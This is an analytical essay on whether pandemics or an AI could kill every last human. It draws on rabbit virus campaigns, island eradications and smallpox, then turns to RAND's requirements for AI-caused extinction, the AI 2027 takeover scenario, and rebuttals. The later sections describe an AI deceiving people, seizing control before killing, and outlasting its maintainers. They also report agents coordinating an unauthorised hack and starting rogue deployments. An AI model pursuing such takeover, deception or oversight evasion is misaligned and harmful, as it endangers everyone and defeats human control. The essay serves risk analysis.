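Nobody has tested repeated pandemics on a human population, but Australia has been doing something similar to its wild rabbits for three-quarters of a century. Settlers brought European rabbits to the country in 1859, and by 1950 there were about 600 million, according to *Biological control of rabbits* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In 1950, CSIRO released the myxoma virus, which came from South American relatives of the rabbit and causes the disease myxomatosis.

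The original strain of myxoma virus killed 99.8% of infected rabbits, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. If every rabbit had caught it, only about 1.2 million would have lived, but far more did. Kidman, in *Rabbit plague looms amid calls for new biocontrols*, puts the low point at 100 million, a fall of 83%, while Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, describe a fall of more than 90%. Rapid breeding explains some of the difference, but many rabbits must also have lived because the virus never reached them or because they caught a milder strain.

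Milder strains appeared within two years. Mosquitoes carried the virus, and a rabbit that took longer to die gave them more chances to spread it. Strains that killed between 70% and 95% of infected rabbits soon replaced most of the original. Cooke and colleagues compiled 37 trials spanning 45 years in which researchers had deliberately infected wild-caught rabbits with known strains. They found that the rabbits' resistance also rose quickly in the first ten years. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from one site in the state of Victoria. Survivors of the early outbreaks also had plenty of food and few competitors, so they left many young. Rodriguez's "grace period" might help a human remnant in a similar way.

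From 1968 Australians released European rabbit fleas to carry myxoma virus in places and seasons where mosquitoes spread it poorly. Rabbit numbers fell again, but resistance rose again and the population recovered. In Britain, where the fleas were already present when myxomatosis arrived in 1953, resistance built up more slowly. Cooke and colleagues suggest that British rabbits may have survived the early years partly because some avoided infection. If so, few of the breeding animals had been infected and lived, which would explain why resistance spread slowly. Animals that survive by avoiding a disease may be no more resistant when it does reach them.

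By the 1990s, according to Kidman, Australia had about 300 million rabbits. A second, quite different virus began to spread in 1995 and was officially released in 1996. It causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which attacks the liver. *A sensitive and specific blocking ELISA for the detection of rabbit calicivirus* reports that death rates were as high as 95% in dry, warm parts of the country, but that the virus was much less effective in cool, wet parts.

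The probable reason is that many rabbits in cool, wet districts carry a harmless relative of the new virus, which gives them partial protection. Liu, Fordham and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution and Prevalence of the Australian Non-Pathogenic Rabbit Calicivirus*, tested 1,805 blood samples from 78 sites and found signs of the harmless virus at 53. Those sites had an average of 573 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 308 at the others. In experiments, the protection saved at most about half of the rabbits that would otherwise have died, and it faded after about eight weeks. The harmless virus had probably been in the country since the first wild rabbits arrived, long before a related virus was used to kill them. Any further release from the same family of viruses would probably spare the same districts, which makes this a good example of correlated survival.

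Liu and colleagues explain that myxomatosis spreads best near water and in humid country, where mosquitoes are plentiful, while rabbit haemorrhagic disease was most effective in hot, dry country. The second virus was therefore strongest in some of the places where the first was weakest. This is the effect Turchin and colleagues would fear from a mixture of pathogens, because sufficiently different diseases can reach some of the hosts that the others miss. Even so, neither virus reached every rabbit, and together they left a great many alive.

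The second virus also became less effective. Mutze, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Recovery of South Australian rabbit populations*, followed two populations that stayed low from 1995 to 2002 and then grew five- to tenfold between 2003 and 2010. The most likely explanation is that more infected rabbits were surviving, since infection rates held steady or rose slightly. Good pasture was not the cause, because rainfall was below average.

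In 2017 the authorities released another strain of the haemorrhagic disease virus to boost the fading effect of the first. *The impact of RHDV-K5 on rabbit populations in Australia* reports that volunteers at 219 sites recorded an average fall of 34% in a month, but professional monitors at 22 sites found almost no effect, with similar changes whether or not anyone had released the virus nearby. The professional counts deserve more weight because they included sites without a nearby release and because inexperienced counters can badly miscount animals at night. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* reports that rabbit numbers at 13 sites in the Adelaide Hills were on average 28% higher eleven weeks after a later release of the same strain than before it, much like the change at untreated sites. Many of the rabbits may already have been immune from earlier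 infections. Under the multipandemic equation, each release would have halved the population again.

The most effective recent strain was never officially released. It turned up in Australia in 2015, could overcome immunity to the older virus, and killed young rabbits that would have survived the older one. *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* (Ramsey, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports that rabbit numbers fell by an average of 60% across 18 sites between 2014 and 2018. At the six sites monitored until 2022, the average reduction was 64%. But the new strain largely replaced the older one, and by the end of the study fewer than 3% of adult rabbits had antibodies showing infection with the older virus. Ramsey and colleagues expect the rabbits to recover eventually, as they did after the first two viruses.

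Kidman puts Australia's current rabbit population at about 200 million and rising. All these national totals are rough, and this one comes from an article about campaigners who want money for a new virus. If it is roughly right, Australia still has about a third as many rabbits as it had in 1950.

### What rabbits can and cannot show about people

The Australian programme has used feedback for most of its history. Scientists count rabbits at a network of sites, test their blood and look for a new strain when the old one becomes less effective. Janssen (2025), in *Rabbit Control*, reports that a virus begins to lose its effect after about 10 to 15 years, and that choosing, testing and registering a replacement takes 8 to 10 years. In July 2026 the Australian Government announced A$2.6 million towards finding the next candidates (*New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol*).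 This feedback shows how well a virus is working across whole regions, but it doesn't locate a particular rabbit that three earlier viruses have missed.

But the programme is a poor test of whether viruses could cause extinction, because Australia has never relied on them to kill every rabbit. It wants to protect farms and native plants cheaply, and it must show regulators that a new strain will not harm other species. An attacker who wanted no survivors would not accept those limits and might move much faster.

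Rabbit populations also regrow and evolve resistance faster than human populations could, and on both counts repeated releases would be more dangerous to people than they have been to rabbits. The South Australian populations grew five- to tenfold in about seven years, whereas people growing at the pre-industrial rate would need 170 to 240 years. Wild rabbits rarely live beyond three years, so natural selection could change them noticeably within a decade. A human population would need centuries to evolve as much resistance, and a series of attacks might be over by then.

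People can learn within a single lifetime. A rabbit cannot hear that its neighbours are dying and isolate itself for a year, or work out which insect is carrying the disease. Humans have done such things many times, sometimes long before they understood what caused an illness. It is hard to say whether this ability would make up for slow breeding and slow evolution in a society that had lost most of its doctors and laboratories. It would help most among people who were already hard to reach, since keeping strangers away requires very little technology.

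Janssen writes that the rabbit viruses "are not an eradication tool", even though they have cut rabbit numbers by more than 90% in some areas. CSIRO advises land managers always to combine them with conventional methods such as poisoned bait, shooting and destroying burrows, all of which require somebody to go where the rabbits are. On Marion Island, where the aim was to remove every cat, people followed a virus with years of hunting.

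## What has it taken to remove the last members of a population?

Conservationists have spent decades trying to kill every cat, goat or rat on islands where these animals destroy native wildlife. Their records show what happens when only a few animals are left, and whether anyone has to go looking for them. The eradication of smallpox provides a similar record for a virus. Both are imperfect analogies for human survivors.

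### The cats of Marion Island

Marion Island is a cold, volcanic South African territory of 290 square kilometres in the southern Indian Ocean. People brought five cats there in 1949. The population grew by 26% a year from about 2,139 cats in 1975 to 3,405 in 1977, according to *The effects of artificial control on the feral cat Felis catus Linnaeus* (Bloomer, 1991), a thesis by Jonathan Bloomer, who led the hunting for a season. The cats were killing some 450,000 seabirds a year.

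In March 1977 the programme released a cat virus, which its planners expected to leave some cats alive. The population fell by 54% in 18 months and was down to about 615 by 1982. But the decline had slowed from roughly 40% a year to 24%, and numbers seemed to be levelling off. As Mongabay's *Hard but worth it* (2017) explains, the virus became less effective as the cats grew scarcer.

Full-scale hunting began in 1986, with pairs of hunters walking the island, mostly at night. Bloomer's records show how much harder each kill became. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those records.

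| Season | Hours of night hunting | Cats seen | Cats shot dead | Hours per kill | Share of sightings ending in a kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1986–87 | 2,768 | 1,395 | 393 | 7 | 28% |
| Summer 1987–88 | 2,999 | 786 | 174 | 17 | 22% |
| Summer 1988–89 | 3,437 | 603 | 124 | 28 | 21% |
| Winter 1989 | 708 | 119 | 35 | 20 | 29% |
| Summer 1989–90 | 1,933 | 191 | 31 | 62 | 16% |

Hunters spent most of the extra effort finding cats. But over the four summers, the share of sighted cats that they killed also fell. These cats may have been warier than the others or lived on rougher ground, like the better-hidden groups in the earlier model. However, the hunters did as well in winter as in their first summer, which is a reason for caution.

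The hunters used feedback throughout. They logged each sighting on a map, reviewed the results after every session and concentrated on places where they had seen cats. When shooting stopped working, they turned to trapping. It had looked hopeless in the 1970s, when one trial took about 700 hours per cat. But a different kind of trap, set for individual cats, succeeded once few were left. *The Cathunting Programme* (Bester, 2015) dates the last captures to July 1991. The team kept checking until 1993. According to Mongabay, the whole effort took 19 years and cost about $800,000.

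Three of those years were wasted between the decision that hunting was feasible and the start of the main hunt. The cats kept breeding while officials evaluated reports and found the money. By 1990 the teams had shot or trapped 952 cats, far more than the estimate for 1982. Even a long campaign achieves little if the population replaces its losses as fast as they occur. On Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, ten years of intermittent control removed 522 cats without clearing the island. A later campaign did clear it, catching 761 cats in 6,298 days of fieldwork, according to *How the feral cats of Australia's sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island were successfully eradicated*, from ACAP, an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels.

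### The last thousand goats

In the Galápagos, the last goats on Santiago Island cost far more each to remove than the others. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from Santiago, which is twice the size of Marion, in four and a half years for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats, just over 1% of the total, took a third of the time and money. They cost an average of $2,000 each, compared with about $52 for the others, and the very last cost more than $10,000 each.

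Experience made the next campaign, on Isabela, much cheaper. Crews hunting mainly from helicopters killed 62,818 goats in two years on this island, the largest in the group, at less than a tenth of Santiago's cost per hectare. The final phase still took about fifteen months and accounted for only 7% of the goats, even though stragglers were easier to find because goats seek one another's company. A few goats remained in the south of the island, where there is a small town.

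Better tools can therefore greatly reduce the cost of finding the last animals. But the goats on Isabela had learned nothing from the campaign on Santiago, so they were no better at hiding.

### Poison in place of search

Rats and mice are too small and too numerous to hunt one at a time, so conservationists usually spread poisoned bait over an entire island. If every rodent eats enough of it, nobody has to find any of them. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 1,550 attempts to remove invasive animals from islands since 1872. Excluding unfinished attempts and islands that animals later reinvaded, 88% succeeded. Rat eradications, which nearly always used poison, also had an 88% success rate, compared with 87% for cats and 73% for mice. Failures often go unreported, so the true rates may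 be lower.

This is strong evidence that the last members of a population can be removed without anyone hunting them down. Complete coverage can be enough, and disease may have wiped out the native rats of Christmas Island this way. But half of the islands cleared of rats were no larger than about ten hectares, roughly fourteen football pitches. A series of viruses has spread across Australia, a far larger area, and a great many rabbits remain there.

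*Factors leading to successful island rodent eradications following initial failure* (Samaniego, Kappes and colleagues, 2021) lists three conditions for success. The method must put every animal at risk, it must remove animals faster than they breed even when few are left, and no new animals may arrive. Eradications failed mainly because the method didn't put every animal at risk, for example when there were gaps in the bait.

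Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, shows how small a gap can be. In August 2011 helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of bait over its 43 square kilometres. Staff stayed for three months and saw no rats. The following March a visitor saw one, and the population later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, worked out how close the attempt had come. When a population passes through a small number of survivors, chance makes some gene variants commoner and others rarer, and the fewer the survivors, the larger the shift. They compared rats caught before and after the drop and estimated that 60 to 80 had lived through it, or around one in a thousand. (One in a thousand of the human population would be eight million people.)

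The rats that survived on Henderson had no special resistance to the poison, and genetic evidence ruled out new arrivals from the neighbouring islands. For whatever reason, the survivors had not eaten enough bait. For three months, an observer on the island would have seen no sign that the campaign had failed.

Samaniego and colleagues found 17 islands where people had tried again after failing to remove the rats. Fourteen were eventually cleared, twelve on the second attempt and two on the third. Repetition was only part of the reason. Attempts that followed something like today's best practice succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. The planners learned why they had failed and covered the island better, without ever locating a particular rat. Feedback can therefore help even when it doesn't show where the survivors are, as long as the next attempt can still cover everything.

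Some eradications still fail despite better planning. In New Zealand, 29 of 36 attempts against mice succeeded, according to *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, but large, expensive operations failed on Gough Island in the South Atlantic in 2021 and on Midway Atoll in the North Pacific in 2023. On Gough, a camera recorded a surviving mouse (BBC News' *Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice*), and Landcare Research (2022), a New Zealand institute, lists slugs that ate the bait among the overlooked problems. Birand, Hay and colleagues (2026), in *The LAST Mile*, write that even when poisoning kills more than 90% of rodents, the survivors can restore the population within weeks or months, and that finding and removing them remains an enormous challenge.

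### The last cases of smallpox

The campaign against smallpox began with mass vaccination and ended with searching for the remaining cases. The World Health Organization first asked countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, which was a reasonable target in theory. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) cites estimates of 3.5 to 6 for the reproduction number of smallpox. At those values, outbreaks would shrink once 71% to 83% of people were immune, provided that immunity was spread evenly.

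Immunity was not spread evenly. In 1969, a survey in Central Java found that more than 95% of its 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the few people the vaccinators had missed. More effort did not help much, because teams kept revaccinating people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, and kept missing the others. Dyson and colleagues measured the same weakness in mass drug treatment.

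The programme then switched to finding cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. In India, 130,000 health workers searched for cases, aiming to reach 90% of houses every two months. D. A. Henderson, who directed the global programme, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that the first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the searches began.

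The effort against smallpox peaked when the disease was almost gone. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, transcribed the records of 3,255 cases from the final epidemic. Between March and June 1977, the number of field staff in Somalia rose from 381 to 3,301, about one for every case in the epidemic. The world's last naturally acquired case occurred there that October.

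Henderson himself warns against giving search all the credit. He considers a reliable, heat-stable vaccine even more important, and notes that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they could set up programmes to find and contain outbreaks. Vaccination coverage was therefore enough in some countries, but not all.

Smallpox was also easier to eradicate than a human population would be. The virus had to infect a new host within weeks or die out, so a chain of infection could end without anyone discovering it, whereas a family in a forest can survive undiscovered for decades. The searchers also had willing informants. Henderson found that children aged eight to twelve knew which houses had smallpox and were happy to say so.

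### People who stayed hidden

Cohen quotes an epidemiologist who described villagers in Bangladesh hiding from vaccinators under beds and in latrines, and teams chasing them and breaking down doors. People who feared for their lives would try much harder to hide, and some such people have stayed out of reach for a generation.

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 and did not surrender until March 1974, although the island is only about 25 kilometres long. Searchers left letters, leaflets and newspapers to persuade him that the war was over, but he took them for tricks. He surrendered only after his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty.

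Onoda was the only one of four men to evade capture to the end, although the story is usually told as a triumph of evasion. One of his companions gave himself up in 1950, and armed searchers and police shot the other two, in 1954 and 1972. Islanders knew the men were there because the men stole food and killed about thirty people. Most of the people looking for Onoda wanted to take him home alive.

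The Lykovs were harder to find, largely because nobody was looking for them. In 1936 Karp Lykov, a member of a persecuted Russian religious group, took his wife and two children into the Siberian forest, where two more children were born. They lived more than 200 kilometres from the nearest settlement until 1978, when geologists in a helicopter noticed their garden. The mother had starved to death in 1961 after a frost destroyed their crops. The family shows that a few people can disappear for 42 years with very little equipment, but it was not going to found a new population because none of the children had a partner.

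Modern sensors would make it harder to hide as the Lykovs did. Satellites now photograph nearly all the world's land every day, sharply enough to show a new clearing, and heat-sensing cameras can pick out a fire or a warm body at night. A group large enough to last for generations would need fields or hunting grounds, and it would make paths and a good deal of smoke. It would also stand out more in an otherwise empty world. Osama bin Laden evaded the United States for nearly ten years, until 2011, by living behind walls in a Pakistani town, but that method works only while there are towns full of other people.

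But cameras cannot see far through rock or dense forest, and they also pick up heat from other sources, such as deer and fires started by lightning. Searchers have to check every possible sighting, and the targets may have moved by the time anyone arrives.

The island campaigns give a very rough idea of the labour involved. A review quoted in ACAP's *South Africa's Marion Island is still the largest from which feral cats have been eradicated* found that clearing cats from six large islands took an average of 543 person-days per 1,000 hectares, over 5.2 years. At that rate, covering Earth's ice-free land, about 130 million square kilometres, would take some seven billion person-days, or more than five million people working 250 days a year for 5.2 years. Searchers could avoid much of this work by skipping deserts and using satellite images to decide where to look. They would need more labour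 if people moved back into areas already searched, which cats on a small island can do only over short distances.

### Where people differ from cats and goats

These campaigns suggest that coverage and search can substitute for each other. Poison cleared whole islands of rats without a search because people could put it within reach of every rat, and rats eat what they find. When the first method left survivors, as the virus did on Marion, people had to hunt them or start again with better coverage. A weapon meant to kill every human by coverage alone would have to work over an area millions of times larger than most of those islands, against people who would notice their neighbours dying and change what they ate, where they went and whom they met.

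People also warn one another. A cat that escaped a hunter on Marion could not teach other cats how to escape, but one group of human survivors with a radio might teach many others. Communicating is also risky, because a radio can be traced and a captured messenger can reveal information. Survivors who kept silent would be safer from discovery, but each group would have to learn everything for itself.

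People can also attack whoever is hunting them. The only organised resistance to the Galápagos campaign came from humans. Fishermen in dispute with the national park threatened to put goats on islands that had none. People reintroduced goats at least nine times after successful eradications, sometimes as a political weapon. When six goats reappeared on Santiago, monitoring and removing them cost $32,393. Armed survivors who understood what was hunting them could do far more damage than this by attacking its vehicles, sensors and supplies.

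Humans would be an easier target than Marion's cats in one respect, because they reproduce more slowly. At their early rate of growth, the cats could replace an annual loss of about a fifth of their number. Even at the growth rate Rodriguez assumes for survivors, a human population could replace an annual loss of only about 1%, and the world's population grew far more slowly than that for most of history. A pursuer of people could therefore work far more slowly than Marion's hunters and still shrink the population, if it could keep itself running long enough.

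## Could an AI search for survivors and keep going long enough?

An AI hunting the last survivors would need electricity, working computers and machines that could reach remote places. In 2026 people keep all of these running, and an attack that killed almost everyone would kill most of those people too. The AI might then stop working long before it found the remaining survivors.

### RAND's four requirements

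The RAND team that considered extreme global warming ran into this problem when it turned to pandemics. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the sceptical view that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all. They counted only complete extinction, not a collapse that left a viable group of survivors.

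The team did not expect nuclear weapons to meet that standard. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that even explosions over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team could not determine whether an attack with pathogens was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out either, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. He calls it the "key limitation" that some communities would inevitably cut themselves off, so the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them in some other way. The researchers started as sceptics, but their analysis has the same two stages as the argument about survivors, in which a weapon kills most people and something else has to reach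 the rest.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of killing everyone;
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing.

Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed, but he thinks someone could plausibly build one that has them, perhaps unintentionally. Whether an AI would have the first is a separate question from whether it could succeed.

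The list does not include finding people, although the follow-up attacks depend on it. The team also suggests that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a pandemic would not need to be quite as deadly if nuclear strikes also hit the surviving population centres. Somebody would have to locate those centres, and the strikes would do little against Rodriguez's small bands.

The third requirement is endurance. According to the passages in The Sociable, the team expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

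### How long the machines would last

Electricity would probably fail first. Grid operators have to match supply to demand minute by minute, most power stations need regular fuel deliveries, and a fallen line stays down until a crew repairs it. Without people, most large grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Data centres have backup generators, but many store only enough fuel for a day or two. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years, until storms, dirt or worn-out parts disabled it.

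Computer chips last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of these, which is equivalent to roughly 9% of the chips failing per year. Many of these faults are temporary, but even if 9% of an AI's chips failed for good each year and nobody replaced them, about 39% would still work after ten years and just under 1% after fifty. If the AI had started with several million chips, 1% would still be tens of thousands. The AI could therefore run for decades despite chip failures, provided that something kept the power and cooling on.

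The earlier model of ten well-hidden groups can show how much time a pursuer needs. Let *r* be the contact rate for each group, and let *L* be the average time before the pursuer breaks down for good. While *k* groups remain, the pursuer reaches one of them at a combined rate of *kr*, and it breaks down at a rate of 1/*L*. The chance that it reaches the next group before it breaks down is therefore

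*kr* / (*kr* + 1/*L*)

The chance that it reaches all ten groups is the product of these chances with ten groups left, then nine, and so on down to one. If *r* is 1 per year and *L* is one year, this is 10/11 × 9/10 × … × 1/2, or 1 in 11.

| Average time before the pursuer stops | Chance of reaching all ten groups at a contact rate of 1 per year | The same at a rate of 0.1 per year |
|---|---|---|
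| 1 month | 1 in 650,000 | practically none |
| 1 year | 9% | 1 in 185,000 |
| 10 years | 75% | 9% |
| 100 years | 97% | 75% |

Searching ten times as fast helps an AI exactly as much as lasting ten times as long. But an AI that lost power after about a month would almost certainly fail, even against groups it would normally find within a year or so. A faster search could make up for the lost power only if it were almost instantaneous.

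### Taking control first

An AI might avoid the problem by not killing its maintainers until it could do without them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) criticises the RAND team for starting its analysis with the killing. It argues that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI might take control in a similar way, using propaganda or paying people to work for it. Once in charge, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

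This is a strong reply on endurance, because an AI ruler could keep engineers working in the power stations for as long as it needed them and have them build the robots that would replace them.

One reader commented that the article should have given a concrete example of a strategy. The reader also thought that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques for causing extinction, and that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons better at killing everyone. Another commenter replied that control does make killing easier, as many genocides have shown, because a ruler can turn one part of a population against another. An AI that stayed in control would also not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years.

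The reply is convincing about people who live under the AI's rule, because it would know where they were, but less so about people who never submitted. Onoda stayed in the forest after Japan surrendered in 1945, and an uncontacted people cannot surrender to a government it has never heard of. Against such groups, unlimited time helps only if the pursuer reaches them faster than new ones form. At a contact rate of 0.01 per year, population growth would nearly cancel the losses. However, the AI would also hold the land that hidden groups needed to grow, and could survey it repeatedly. Control would make extinction much easier, but the AI would still have to find the people outside its control.

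### Robots before the attack

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with two endings. In the darker one, the leading AI could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but it waits for robots because people might still manage to "pull the plug". Meanwhile, it advises governments and wins their trust. During 2028 it directs human workers in building new factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year.

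One estimate is that a fully autonomous robot economy would at first double in about a year, while the modern human economy takes roughly twenty. A car factory already produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. The estimated growth is even faster while the robots can trade with people.

In 2029 the American AI and its Chinese rival agree to merge, under cover of a peace treaty. The merged AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the few who survive. By then the AI no longer needs anyone to maintain it, which meets RAND's third requirement.

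The scenario could have included any imaginable weapon, but the dozen it gives its superintelligence do not reach everybody, so it adds drones to pursue the remaining survivors. It is therefore a poor example for anyone who thinks that several pathogens would make pursuit unnecessary. It also gives little support to the claim that pursuit would succeed, because it covers the drones in half a sentence and leaves out how they find anyone and how long it takes.

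A large enough stockpile of robots could make up for a complete lack of repairs. Based on the cat campaigns, searching all the Earth's ice-free land would take about seven billion person-days. If one robot working every day did as much as one field worker, the twelve million robots made in a year could finish in about nineteen months. If half broke down each year and nobody repaired them, those twelve million would wear out with about a tenth of the land unsearched, but two years' output would finish in fourteen months. These estimates are optimistic because, unlike the cats, human survivors could shoot at their hunters.

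### Defenders with AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of advanced AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), he points out that medicine in the story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet defences against a biological attack have hardly improved. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

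Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and thinks a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Stopping measles would take the upper end of his range, because common estimates of its reproduction number run from 12 to 18, and a tenfold cut would leave it above 1 and still able to spread.

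He does not expect humans to win easily. A full biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he accepts that these measures would not cover mirror bacteria or tiny armed drones. But he thinks neither of those could produce the sudden, clean win in the story. An AI already in a powerful position might then decide not to attack, because even a partial failure would risk that position.

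If the first strike partly failed, the pursuer would have far more people to find. The drones in AI 2027 face a few sailors and preppers. A strike that killed 90% of people would leave 800 million survivors, many of them warned and armed, and some with AI systems of their own. They could attack the power supplies and factories that the pursuit depends on, which would leave the pursuer less time.

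Buterin sets three conditions for such a defence. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The leading AI must also be unable to hack everyone else's defences and disable them all at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that nobody sees a reason to prepare. Buterin is unusually hopeful about the second condition because he expects developers with good AI tools to find the flaws in their software before they release it.

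Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, agreed in the comments below Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that a friendly AI of comparable ability could foil any particular plan of attack, including one that used biological weapons. But in his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to people, and the leading AI has used its head start to prevent the creation of rivals. He feared that even a friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind. The leading AI could also fund some defensive research for show while neglecting the projects that would stop it.

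Another commenter, Tom Davidson, thought this neglect might expose the AI, because the company's staff could ask human experts to list the best defences and see which ones the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what an omission meant. Davidson also thought a six-month lead would matter little if the physical machinery for a takeover took years to build. Lukas Finnveden warned against counting on rival AIs to protect us. If several were misaligned and none was friendly, they might well join forces against humanity and share the gains.

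Abram Demski rejected Buterin's approach of examining one weapon at a time. He argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can describe. His argument is a good reason not to treat RAND's three scenarios as a complete list, but it does not support the case for pursuit. If the unknown method killed everyone at once, the AI would not need to search for survivors or outlast them, and if it took years, the AI would still need power and repairs.

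Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war, and said the authors had been under pressure to keep it simple. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one side gets far ahead of everyone else, and Kokotajlo accepts that a capable friendly rival could defend people. They disagree about which of these situations is more likely. The scenario's ending depends on the AI having beaten almost all opposition before it attacks.

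### Human hunters

A human group trying to kill every survivor would have some advantages over a machine. Its members could question prisoners, change their plans and cross rough country. They could also repair their own tools and eat whatever the survivors ate, without needing a power grid or a chip factory.

But people are not always good at finding other people. In 1830 the colonial government of Tasmania sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled part of the island to drive out its Aboriginal inhabitants. In seven weeks the line captured two people and killed two. Over the next few years George Augustus Robinson, travelling with Aboriginal guides, persuaded most of those who remained to surrender by making promises that the government did not keep. Many of them died in exile on Flinders Island, though Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today. Deception worked after the search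 had failed, which suggests that RAND's fourth requirement would matter during a hunt as well as before it.

A human group's main weakness is that its members age, fall ill, quarrel and change their minds. A group that starts with 100 people and loses 10% of its members each year would have about 35 left after ten years and 14 after nineteen, which is how long it took to clear Marion Island of cats. Anyone who deserted could warn the survivors. Recruiting replacements would be difficult in an almost empty world, so the group would have to raise children to share its aim. Finally, it would have to kill its own members, because humanity would otherwise survive through them.

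An AI could avoid most of these troubles. Its copies would not age, and each could immediately share what it had learned from a failed search. If machines could maintain themselves, an AI would be able to keep searching far longer than any human group, but until they can, a human group is better able to sustain itself.

### Software and robots in late 2026

Current AI systems are far less capable than the ones in these scenarios. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to physical systems and resisting shutdown.

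AI's limited abilities are reassuring only as long as they stay limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of the risk report that the AI company Anthropic issued in August 2026. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR had more non-public data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that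 the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of another company over several days. This is evidence that AI systems can adapt together, though only in software.

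An AI acting against its developers would also need to keep its software running somewhere they wouldn't notice it or switch it off. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's work on this danger earlier in the year, the agents of February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. Later models may do better, but even a well-hidden copy would run on computers that people power and repair.

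Robots are much further from meeting RAND's third requirement. The market research firm Counterpoint, cited by the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments have quadrupled this year, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) quotes one robotics founder's estimate that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and only a few thousand are doing any work.

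Companies are planning for many more. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla might ship its first humanoids to customers in 2027. The logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In the AI 2027 scenario, factories produce a million robots a month, nearly 190 times the rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter. Shipments would reach that rate in about four years if they kept quadrupling annually, but few industries have ever sustained such growth for that long.

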